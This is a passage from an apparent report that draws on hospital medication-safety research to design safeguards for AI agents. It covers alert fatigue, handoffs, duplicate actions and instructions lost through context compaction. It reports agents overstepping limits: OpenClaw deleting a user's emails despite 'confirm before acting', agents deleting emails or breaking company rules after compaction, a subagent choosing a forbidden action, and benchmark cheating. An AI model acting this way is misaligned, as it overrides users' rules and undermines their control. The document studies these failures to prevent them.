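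Few researchers have built this kind of expiry. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, of which 72 deal with what authorises an agent's stored information to influence its actions, 66 with forgetting, and 27 with undoing earlier decisions. They found ways to grant and check permissions but "almost none" to withdraw them dynamically or let them age out. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but they deliberately searched for this kind of work, so the shortage is probably real.

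Ding and colleagues describe two useful exceptions. In one design, a subagent's authority expires within a fixed period after the agent that started it stops running. The other limits how many actions an agent can take under a permission instead of how long the permission lasts, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. The permission to delete old test data could end with the task or after an agreed number of files, whichever comes first. Before starting work that is dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a database, the tool should check that the permission will last long enough.

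## Alerts for duplicate and conflicting instructions

Hospital ordering software can warn doctors when they order a drug the patient is already getting. Doctors at many hospitals override most of these warnings, usually with good reason, but a doctor who overrides them out of habit will also miss real duplicates. Agents need similar warnings about conflicting rules, and protection against carrying out the same instruction twice.

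### How duplicate drug orders arise

Duplicate medication orders became more common at a 400-bed US hospital after it introduced ordering software, even though the software included alerts to prevent them. *Factors contributing to an increase in duplicate medication order errors* (Wetterneck, Walker and Blosky, 2011) reports 48 duplicate-order errors in two intensive care units over about 4,100 patient-days before the change, and 167 over about 4,000 patient-days afterwards. Some of the increase may be due to better detection, because the researchers had alert records to check only after the software was introduced.

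In *Fewer duplicate orders with CPOE?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2011), Wetterneck explains that only one person used to write orders in the paper chart during a ward round. With several computers in the group, two doctors could each order the potassium the team had just agreed on. Identical orders also appeared around shift changes, because doctors going off duty didn't usually mention what they had just ordered.

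The alerts missed some of these duplicates. The software compared the route as well as the drug, so potassium by drip and potassium by mouth didn't match. It also checked only active orders. Once a nurse had given a single dose, the order was complete, and a second order for the same dose raised no alert.

Magid, Forrer and Shaha (2012), in *Duplicate Orders*, describe similar problems at a 205-bed orthopaedic hospital in New York. They checked all active orders once a week for 84 weeks and found 5,442 duplicates among 316,160 orders (1.7%). In 76% of cases, the two orders came from different prescribers. Others arose when an old order stayed active beside its replacement. Under the paper system, a clerk removed the pre-operative orders from the chart when a patient went to surgery. With the software, a doctor had to cancel them; otherwise they stayed active alongside the post-operative orders.

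About 65% of the duplicates came from order sets, which are prewritten groups of orders for common situations. The hospital removed some drugs from these sets, stopped preselecting others, retrained staff, and switched on duplicate alerts for selected drugs. Duplicates fell from 5.0% of active orders in the first week to 0.8% in the last. But the study had no comparison group and began about seven weeks after the software went live, so duplicates may have fallen because staff got used to the software. One of the three researchers worked for the company that made it.

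Duplicates within one prescriber's own orders fell by 91%, and duplicates between prescribers fell by 74%. The smaller drop between prescribers makes sense, because training can help doctors keep track of their own orders but not those a colleague has just placed.

### Why doctors override the alerts

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports 3.5 million duplicate-drug alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh over 31 months. Doctors overrode 94.7% of them. Every 100 inpatient drug orders set off an average of 323 alerts of all kinds. Doctors could type a reason for overriding an alert, but 68% of the typed entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

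Reviewers examined 37 of the overridden duplicate alerts and judged that the doctor had been right to override 32. The sample is small, but if the same share held for all overridden duplicate alerts, doctors wrongly overrode about 450,000 of them.

Override rates vary widely between hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates for duplicate alerts ranging from 29% to 96%. Two of the studies evaluated these overrides separately and found 82% and 98% of them appropriate.

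Many duplicate alerts are unnecessary because they concern normal practice. In Riyadh, a doctor who wanted to prescribe 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate alerts. HealthExec's *HIMSS* describes software that misread a switch from an intravenous painkiller to tablets as three separate orders (the original, the order to stop it and the new one). Redefining what counted as a duplicate cut these alerts by 33%.

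In the Riyadh data, a doctor who overrode every duplicate alert without reading it would have been right at least four times out of five. Doctors learn from experience that reading these alerts rarely changes their decisions, so they stop reading them. True alerts also look much like false ones. Wetterneck says people tend to ignore alerts once more than 15% of them are false.

This is often called alert fatigue, a term that covers two explanations. Clinicians may get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

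The results mostly supported the first explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the second explanation may still apply in some cases. They left duplicate-drug alerts out of their analysis because clinicians overrode almost all of them.

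### Clearer orders and better timing

Changing the medication order itself can work better than adding an alert. At three children's hospitals in Atlanta, doctors often prescribed both paracetamol and ibuprofen "as needed" without specifying which to give first. *Reducing Therapeutic Duplication in Inpatient Medication Orders* (2023) reports that an alert requesting clarification cut these duplicates from 1,485 in 30 days to 818, but the number later rose to 1,208. The hospitals then added "first-line" and "second-line" options to the order. The number fell to 336 and was 277 six months later. The alert also appeared less often because doctors had usually supplied the information already.

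The timing of an alert also matters. Clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, tested a red outline around the checkbox of anything already ordered during the visit. Doctors saw the outline while choosing orders and had nothing to dismiss. Duplicate laboratory tests fell by 49% and duplicate scans by 40%.

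The outline had no clear effect on drug duplicates. They were rare in that department, with 225 in the year before the change, so the estimate is compatible with anything from a halving to more than a doubling.

Hospitals have also narrowed the conditions that trigger an alert. According to Connect Care's *Duplicate Insulin Orders* (2024), the old warnings often appeared for appropriate insulin orders, so a new alert accounts for the type of insulin and the purpose of the dose. *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts* describes alerts for duplicate opioid orders that each appear at most once per patient in 24 hours. Ancker and colleagues' finding on repeated reminders supports this limit.

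### Conflicting rules in an agent's files

Unlike two identical drug orders, two identical rules in an agent's files do little harm at first. They conflict once someone updates one copy and forgets the other. The invented coding agent could have ended up with two report addresses this way.

Software can search for such conflicts, but it raises many false alarms. When dos Santos and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to look for contradictory instructions in 100 instruction files, it flagged 28 files, 12 of them (43%) wrongly. That is nearly three times the rate of false alerts at which, according to Wetterneck, people start to ignore them. The same model was right 93% of the time when it flagged style rules that other software already enforced, so conflicts are probably harder to recognise. A stronger model might do better.

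A detector may also flag compatible rules, such as "ask before deleting" and the exception for old test data. The Atlanta result suggests that recording each rule's scope and precedence would prevent more conflicts than a better detector would. The best time to show a possible conflict is probably while someone is writing the new rule, because that person knows whether it should replace the old one.

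### When one action runs twice

An agent can also carry out a single instruction twice. Two subagents may do the same job because neither has information about the other, much like the two doctors who both ordered potassium. Retries can cause the same problem even with one agent. If a payment goes through but the reply gets lost, the agent's software may treat the request as failed and send it again. In Khan's tests, some agent frameworks reported a time-out even though the tool's action still took effect, which could lead to this kind of retry.

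A unique request identifier prevents the second payment:

1. Before the first attempt, the agent's software creates an identifier for this payment and saves it.
2. It sends the identifier with the request.
3. The payment service checks whether it has seen the identifier before. If not, it records the identifier, makes the payment and stores the result.
4. If the agent's software has to retry, it sends the same identifier. The service finds the stored result and returns it without paying again.

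The service has to keep the identifier after the payment is complete. The duplicate check at Wetterneck's hospital had no such record, so a dose that a nurse had already given raised no alert. The service also has to record the identifier and the payment together, because a crash between the two steps could leave no reliable record of whether the payment was made.

Each payment needs its own identifier, which any retry should reuse. Comparing the contents of two requests isn't enough to detect a duplicate, because a company may owe the same supplier the same amount twice, just as a patient may need a second dose of potassium. The agent's software should create the identifier, because a model that has lost part of its history in compaction might retry the payment with a new identifier.

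If two subagents each create their own identifier for the same job, they would still pay twice, so the parent agent should assign one identifier when it hands out the job. Alternatively, subagents can claim jobs from a shared list before they start. A claim should expire if the subagent stops responding, so that another can take over. But the first subagent may only have been slow, and both could then pay, so the payment service still needs to check the job's identifier.

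### Permission prompts and tired users

A permission prompt, like a hospital alert, interrupts someone so they can decide whether an action should go ahead. If nearly all of an agent's requests are reasonable, a user who approves every one will nearly always be right and may stop reading them. This approval fatigue is an inference from the hospital evidence, but users and clinicians have much the same incentives.

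The important measure is how many harmful requests users approve. Developers could test this by having an agent make a few clearly unacceptable requests in a test project and counting how many of them users refuse. A high overall approval rate wouldn't prove that users had stopped reading, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors were careless.

Users complain both about agents that ask too little and about agents that ask too much. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reports of agents not working as users expected. The agent took a consequential action without asking in 276 reports, and asked when it should have gone ahead in 81. These counts don't show which problem is more common, since people are more likely to post about lost files than about an extra click.

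In a follow-up study, the failures that 73 experienced users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Fewer prompts would make agents less tiring to use, but this finding suggests developers can't count on users to notice afterwards when an agent should have asked.

### Whether a model tires of alerts

A model doesn't get tired as a doctor does. Each session starts with the same trained model and no record of the alerts it dismissed in earlier sessions, unless someone has saved them. But both explanations that Ancker and colleagues tested could have equivalents in agents. Many warnings in the context could make the relevant one harder to use, since Poikarayil and colleagues found that extra text made a small model less accurate. And if the last 20 warnings in a long session were false, that is evidence that the next one is false too. An agent could even save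 a note that a certain warning is usually wrong, which could lead it to dismiss that warning in later sessions.

Developers can test this more easily than hospitals can. They could show copies of the same agent an alert about a real conflict after 0, 10 or 50 false alarms, and compare how often the copies in each group act on it.

An agent may acknowledge every alert and still not act on it. Claude Code pointed out conflicts between instruction files and code in almost every run and still mostly followed the outdated file. Asking the model to give a reason before it overrides an alert may not help much. It would probably write something more convincing than "Gjgfh", but a fluent reason isn't evidence that the override was right. If a conflict is serious, the software should hold the action until someone has resolved it.

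### When to block, ask or log

When software flags an action, it can block the action, ask someone, or let it go ahead and log it for later review. Let *q* be the chance that the flagged action is a mistake, *H* the harm if the mistake goes ahead, and *D* the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Asking costs *a* in time and attention, and the person asked catches a real mistake with probability *r*. If that person always approves legitimate actions, the expected costs are:

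- **Block:** (1 − *q*)*D*
- **Ask:** *a* + *q*(1 − *r*)*H*
- **Log:** *qH*

The best response to a flagged action is the one that does the least harm on average. Suppose one flagged action in ten is a mistake, and that letting a mistake through does 1,000 units of harm, wrongly blocking an action does 100 and asking a person does 1. Logging the action and letting it proceed then does 100 units of harm on average, and blocking it does 90. Asking an attentive person who catches 90% of mistakes does only 11, but asking a tired person who catches 10% does 91, slightly worse than blocking. Every unnecessary question can make people less likely to catch mistakes when the question is important, so the harm from asking goes beyond the few seconds it takes.

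How much harm blocking does depends heavily on the action. Horng and colleagues describe a laboratory that required doctors to telephone before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests on the same patient. Doctors called about only 3% of blocked orders, which suggests that most of the repeats were unnecessary. In a randomised trial, by contrast, an alert against prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic co-trimoxazole sharply reduced use of the combination but delayed treatment for four patients. The ethics board ended the trial early.

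Logging prevents very little. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning, and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The hospital used different levels for different types of error, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the reminders did little more than a log would, and they also took up doctors' attention.

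For an agent, the three responses might work like this:

| Situation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A payment request arrives again with the same identifier | Block, and return the first result | Blocking a retry costs almost nothing |
| A second subagent tries to claim a job | Block while the first claim is valid | The first subagent is already doing the job |
| A note of unclear origin appears to lift "ask before deleting" | Ask the developer who gave the rule | The agent could permanently delete files |
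| Two files give different addresses for a report | Ask before sending, then correct the files | Nobody can unsend a report |
| The same rule appears in two files | Log | The copies agree for now |
| A detector suspects a conflict between two style rules | Log | False alarms are common and mistakes are easy to fix |

Logging helps only if someone reads the log. The agent should also save the answer to each question it asks, along with who gave it and what it applies to, so that it doesn't have to ask again in the next session.

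## Handing over to another clinician or a subagent

Hospitals that trained doctors in a structured handoff called I-PASS recorded fewer errors afterwards, but two randomised trials found no clear benefit to patients. AI agents hand work over to subagents and, through compaction, to themselves. They usually pass on the task but often lose the limits on how to do it. Storing those limits outside the summary prevents most of this loss, though nobody appears to have tested what happens when someone later withdraws a limit.

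### The five parts of an I-PASS handoff

Amy Starmer and her team developed I-PASS in 2011, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. The letters stand for the five parts of the handoff. The last column below uses the invented patient from the first section to show how an intensive care doctor might hand over to a doctor on a general ward.

| Part | What it covers | The invented patient |
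|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How ill the patient is | Stable, but at risk of a clot while off the blood thinner |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan | The procedure took place this morning. The patient is on the hospital's brand of heart drug in place of the home brand. |
| Action list | What the receiver has to do, and when | Decide this evening whether to restart the blood thinner. Stop the acid suppressant today. |
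| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | If there is any bleeding, leave the blood thinner paused and call the surgeon. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up the handoff and asks questions | "I'll stop the acid suppressant now and decide on the blood thinner tonight, unless there's bleeding." |

In a read-back, the receiving doctor summarizes the handover so that the first doctor can correct any misunderstanding before leaving. If the ward doctor's summary left out the acid suppressant, the intensive care doctor would have a chance to notice. Read-back is less useful when the first doctor has forgotten something, because the receiving doctor can only repeat what they heard.

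The action list also gives each paused drug an owner and a time for review, unlike the open-ended pause in the apixaban case.

### What I-PASS has achieved

The best-known test of I-PASS took place in nine paediatric training programmes in the US and Canada. Researchers counted errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then counted again over the same six months of the following year. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports that errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, or injuries caused by an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

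The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. This is less likely because injuries that no one could have prevented stayed at about the same rate, and the doctors who classified each incident didn't know whether it happened before or after the training, though the nurses who collected the incidents did.

Handoffs improved at all nine sites, but errors clearly fell at only six. At one site they fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that site the overall reduction would be about 17%. Medication errors fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that I-PASS would prevent the drug errors described in earlier sections.

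It is also unclear which part of the programme worked. Besides the five-part format, the hospitals introduced a two-hour workshop, role-playing, an online module, observation by senior doctors, and a publicity campaign with posters and a logo. A developer can give an agent the format but not the workshop or the posters, so a study of the whole package can't show how much of the benefit would carry over to agents.

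A later study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022), covered 32 hospitals and several medical specialties. The share of spoken handoffs with all five parts rose from 20% to 66%. Receivers gave a summary back in 31% of handoffs before the programme and 83% after it. Reported adverse events related to handoffs fell by 47%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study: I-PASS Handoff Program Helps Reduce Patient Harm* (2022).

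The 47% is less reliable than the figures from the nine sites. The junior doctors reported these events themselves in surveys, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Doctors who have just been through a campaign to improve handoffs may be less inclined to blame a handoff for an injury.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Jorro-Barón and colleagues (2021) introduced I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina in random order, using the units still waiting as a comparison. Handoffs became more complete, but there were 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS. The data are compatible with anything from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so a modest benefit is still possible.

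Salud Equitativa's *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* (2018) describes a similar trial in eight intensive care units. Staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but patients didn't leave sooner or spend less time on a ventilator. Communication errors fell by 3%, according to Periop Leader. The result for patients isn't very surprising, since the length of a stay in intensive care depends far more on the illness than on the handoffs.

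The improvement in the handoffs themselves seems real and can last. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found them still much better after 18 months, again with no clear change in readmissions. Overall, I-PASS reliably gets doctors to pass on more information, but how much harm this prevents is uncertain.

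### Compaction as a handoff to oneself

Compaction is like a shift change in which the outgoing doctor writes a note and then loses all memory of the shift. The same model continues the work, but it has only the summary and can't go back to check what a sentence in it meant.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting", and then watched it rapidly delete her emails. Business Insider reported that she had to run to her Mac mini.

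One person's account can't establish why an agent ignored a rule, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the incident under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The program compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that didn't approve any deletion.

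In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The rule requiring approval was still in the summary in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the rule was missing.

Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One reason may be that some summaries also changed the task, which repeating the rule doesn't correct. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary listed the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

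Wang and colleagues then tested several ways of compacting text on a wider range of material. They inserted 15 different rules, such as one against sending messages on the user's behalf, into long histories of chats, tool use and online research. On average, 17% of the rules survived compaction. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest model in this test, kept between 7% and 98% of them, depending on the material and the summary prompt.

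Rules near the end of a history generally survived more often than rules at the start. Calling a rule important or repeating it also helped, though the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 repeats. Explicitly telling the summarising model to keep such rules raised the survival rate in chat histories from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

The chat histories were unusually difficult. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations, with the rule in the first message, and the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. But rules also disappeared from more natural material. Wang and colleagues took 126 rules that people had written in requests to coding agents, and the best method kept 29% of them.

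### Limits on conduct disappear first

Larger models lose fewer rules but still lose some. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one test, an agent had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules against cheating barred it from copying the original, accessing the internet, or submitting a program that merely wrapped or adapted the original.

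The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the summary prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. A rule that drops out of one summary can't return in the next, because each new summary builds on the last.

Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the gap may be due to how often each model compacted its context, since losses build up over a run.

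Yet compacting earlier and more often barely changed how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover most of what it needs for the task by re-reading its own files, whereas a rule given only in conversation exists nowhere else. A developer who looks only at task scores could easily miss that rules were lost. The lost rules don't explain the cheating in these runs, however, because it began before the first compaction.

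Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Of the 269 instructions users had given before a compaction, 81% were still in the next summary. The summaries omitted only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits such as "don't touch this file".

The 81% is far higher than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. The people in these sessions used Claude Code, probably with stronger models, and more than a third of their instructions described features to build, which summaries rarely omit. Another model, acting as judge, estimated the 81%, and a second judge estimated about 75%. All the models in these experiments now have successors, which may keep more of the rules.

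Losing a rule changes what agents do. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break the rule. With the rule in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, and was 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without any rule, the models took the same actions 47% of the time, since most of these actions are normal unless a company bans them.

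Compaction had much less effect on rules that models tend to follow anyway. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not giving out a customer's social security number. An agent's training can make up for a missing safety norm, but not for a missing local rule such as "ask before deleting".

Chen also had some models continue from summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM-5.1's. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the differences are large enough to suggest that developers should take as much care choosing the model that writes the summary as choosing the one that does the work.

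These rates probably overstate the problem in normal use, because Chen limited the summaries to very few words. In a separate comparison, summaries kept 88% of rules with a 300-word limit and 23% with a 15-word limit.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Since summaries lose rules so easily, Wang and colleagues tried storing the rules in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to the list. After each compaction, the software attaches the list to the summary.

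This method kept between 90% and 95% of the rules. Agents then followed them 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone. The test gave agents only two options, so they scored close to 54% even with no rule at all.

The method was least reliable for rules about actions, such as the one against sending messages, keeping 88% of them compared with 97% of simple preferences. It could also miss the invented developer's "ask before deleting". The small model is prompted to record an instruction only if it clearly applies beyond the current task, and the developer never said whether this one did. It would be safer to record a rule that protects files and ask the developer whether it applies to later tasks.

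In Chen's version, the software puts each rule back into the context word for word after every compaction. Violations returned to 0% in all seven models, and the method added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents also completed 99% of the permitted actions that Chen tried, so the method didn't make them overcautious.

Claude Code re-reads a project's main instruction file after compaction, so a developer who wants a rule to last can write it there instead of in the chat.

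### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can also mention a rule without presenting it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a company that wants to send a document to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and the review hasn't happened. One agent recognizes the problem, but the handoff describes the missing approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

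Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials of this kind with six model configurations. The first agent always identified the requirement. The second agent never chose the forbidden action when the handoff included the requirement in full, but chose it 61% of the time when the handoff left the approval for someone unnamed to sort out later.

They describe a full requirement with four fields: its stop status (whether it blocks the action), the condition that lifts the block, the person or team who can meet that condition, and a safe alternative in the meantime. To test the fields, they restored some or all of them in 64 damaged handoffs. Two set-ups of the second agent then worked from each version, giving 128 runs per row.

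| Fields restored | Second agent recognised the block | Second agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the condition | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except who can meet it | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except the alternative | 91.4% | 0% |

Most of the reduction in forbidden actions came from restoring the stop status. In a related test, restoring that status alone cut forbidden actions from 81% to 0%, while restoring only the condition left them at 73%.

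This result depends partly on the experiment's design, however, because the second agent had instructions to stop at an explicit block and continue past a mere caveat. Without those instructions, an agent might have stopped at the caveat too or ignored the block, depending on how cautious it was. The forbidden actions were also abstract options in invented office tasks. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that a summary can weaken a requirement.

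Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoffs as they were and told the second agent to check that it had authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%. The check protects only the agent that makes it. If that agent passes the same text on, the next one will still read that the approval is a formality.

### A model brief for a subagent

Every handoff is another chance to lose a rule, so it is worth asking whether the work needs a subagent before writing a brief. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that could delegate with agents that worked alone in *MS-Eval*. They judged that 77 of their 166 office tasks didn't need delegation. Across all the tasks, delegating generally raised costs, and the two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also did worse with it. The comparison didn't measure whether rules reached the subagents.

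Suppose the invented coding agent needs help with its test folder. The developer has confirmed that "ask before deleting" still applies, the release is out, and the earlier permission to delete old test data without asking no longer applies. The brief below combines the parts of I-PASS with the four fields from Sun and colleagues, and adds an identifier and a source for the rule.

| Part | Text of the brief |
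|---|---|
| Risk | High. The team still needs some of these files and may be unable to recover them. |
| Summary | The team wants to tidy the test folder now that the release is out. This job is only to find files that might be unnecessary. |
| Action | List each file that no test uses, with its size and the date of its last change. Return the list. |
| Instruction 14 | The developer's words were "ask before deleting". |
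| Stop status | Blocked: do not delete any file. |
| Condition | The developer approves the deletion of that particular file. |
| Who can approve | Only the developer. The agent that wrote this brief cannot. |
| Meanwhile | Leave the file in place, add it to the list and carry on. |
| Source | The developer's chat message of 3 March, which the developer confirmed today. |
| If something goes wrong | If a script would delete files, don't run it. Report it in the final message. |
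| Summary back | Before using any tool, state the task, instruction 14, who can approve a deletion, and what to do without approval. |
| On return | Repeat instruction 14 in the final message and name any files that await a decision. |

The brief includes the developer's exact words because "blocked" is an interpretation of them that a later reader may need to check. The last row is there because a subagent usually returns only its final message, and that message is a second handoff in the other direction.

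The brief doesn't mention the release freeze or the old permission to delete test data. The subagent starts without the parent's notes, so it has no old instructions to discard, and mentioning a cancelled rule could mislead it, as obsolete facts misled the models that Poikarayil and colleagues tested. If the subagent might find the old permission in a project file, correcting the file is better than mentioning the permission in the brief.

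Software should compare the subagent's summary of its brief with the team's list of current instructions, because a parent agent that lost a rule in compaction would write a brief without it and then accept a summary that also lacked it. With an identifier and four fixed fields, a program could do most of the comparison and withhold the subagent's tools until everything matched.

No published study appears to have tested whether read-back makes subagents follow their instructions. Read-back may help subagents less than it helps doctors, because a model can repeat a rule perfectly and then break it. The agent that asked to send the vendor document had just acknowledged that the approval was missing. For deletions, the tool should therefore also require the developer's approval, whatever the subagent has said.

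### When someone withdraws a preserved rule

A system that preserves rules also preserves withdrawn ones. Suppose a developer types "no merges until I say so" in the chat, and the software adds this to its separate list. Two weeks later the developer writes "we're merging again". The freeze is still on the list, so the software puts it back into the context after every compaction. The withdrawal is an ordinary sentence in a long conversation, so the next summary may well omit it. The agent would then have the old rule and no sign that it had ended.

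The method that Wang and colleagues describe is vulnerable to this problem. They define a rule as lasting until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. But their small model only adds entries to the list, and it checks existing entries only to avoid duplicates. It might record "we're merging again" as a new instruction, leaving the agent with two contradictory rules, or it might treat the sentence as a passing remark and record nothing.

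None of the four studies of lost rules tested a rule that had actually been withdrawn. Wang and colleagues checked only whether valid rules survived. In Chen's experiments on ordinary compaction, the rules never changed. Salle and colleagues leave the study of instructions that change over time to future work. Sun and colleagues kept all permissions fixed and suggest that a better test would also include cases where the requirement has actually changed.

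The inbox experiment could provide such a test. In half of the sessions, the user would lift the rule before compaction by telling the agent that it no longer needs approval. Researchers would count deletions without approval where the rule still held, and unnecessary requests for approval where it didn't. A system that preserved every rule forever would do very well on the first count and badly on the second. The published figures of 0% and over 90% cover only the first count, so they measure how well these systems prevent omission errors, but they don't measure commission errors.

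As with end dates, an outdated permission is usually more dangerous than an outdated prohibition. Until someone has tested withdrawals, it would be sensible to restore prohibitions automatically after compaction but recheck permissions first.

A better list would give each entry an identifier, a status and a condition for ending, and the software would restore only the active entries. The user should be able to change the status through a button or command outside the conversation, so that the change doesn't depend on a model detecting it in a message. If the user cancels an entry, subagents that are already running would still have the old brief, so the software would also have to send them the cancellation.

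## Measuring whether errors and harm fall

Programmes that combine several of these hospital practices usually reduce discrepancies between drug lists. Their effect on injuries and readmissions is much less clear, and most trials have been too small to detect a benefit. Anyone auditing an agent's instructions should likewise count the errors and also test their effects.

### What reviews of reconciliation programmes found

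Cochrane's *What interventions improve the accuracy and continuity of medication lists*, published in 2018, covers 25 randomised trials with 6,995 patients in eight countries. Pharmacists did most of the work in 23 of them. The main estimates compare reconciliation with usual care:

| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Effect of reconciliation (95% range) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one discrepancy | 20 | 4,629 | 47% lower (33% to 58% lower) | Very low |
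| Discrepancies per patient | 4 | 1,963 | 1.18 fewer (2.58 fewer to 0.23 more) | Very low |
| Preventable drug injuries | 3 | 1,253 | 63% lower (91% lower to 57% higher) | Very low |
| All drug injuries | 4 | 1,363 | 9% higher (9% lower to 30% higher) | Low |
| Unplanned readmissions | 5 | 1,206 | 28% lower (56% lower to 18% higher) | Moderate |
| Readmissions and emergency visits combined | 4 | 597 | 22% lower (50% lower to 22% higher) | Very low |

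The ranges account only for chance. The certainty rating also reflects problems such as flawed methods and inconsistent results across trials, which is why Cochrane calls even the impressive-looking effect on discrepancies in the first row uncertain.

None of the last four rows shows a clear effect in either direction, but that doesn't mean reconciliation has no effect. Cochrane concludes that it probably made "little or no difference" to readmissions, which seems too strong when the data are compatible with reconciliation more than halving them.

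Two earlier reviews found a similar gap. Mueller and colleagues examined 26 controlled studies, 15 of which they rated as poor. Discrepancies fell in all 17 studies that measured them, but use of hospital care after discharge improved in only two of eight. In *Medication reconciliation during transitions of care as a patient safety strategy*, Kwan and colleagues concluded that reconciliation alone probably doesn't reduce hospital visits after discharge, though it may do so as part of a wider programme.

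*Effectiveness of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation programmes on clinical outcomes at hospital transitions* (2016) pooled 17 studies with 21,342 patients and found 67% fewer hospital visits due to drug injuries, 28% fewer emergency visits and 19% fewer readmissions. Deaths didn't clearly change. But only eight of the studies were randomised, and most of the programmes also included counselling, telephone calls or home visits, which may explain much of the improvement.

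Reconciling medications at more transitions doesn't always seem to help more. In *Pharmacy-led medication reconciliation programmes at hospital transitions*, programmes that covered several transitions cut the share of patients with discrepancies by only 12%, which could be due to chance, while those at admission or discharge alone cut it by two thirds. Only five programmes covered several transitions, so the smaller effect may be because those five were weaker programmes.

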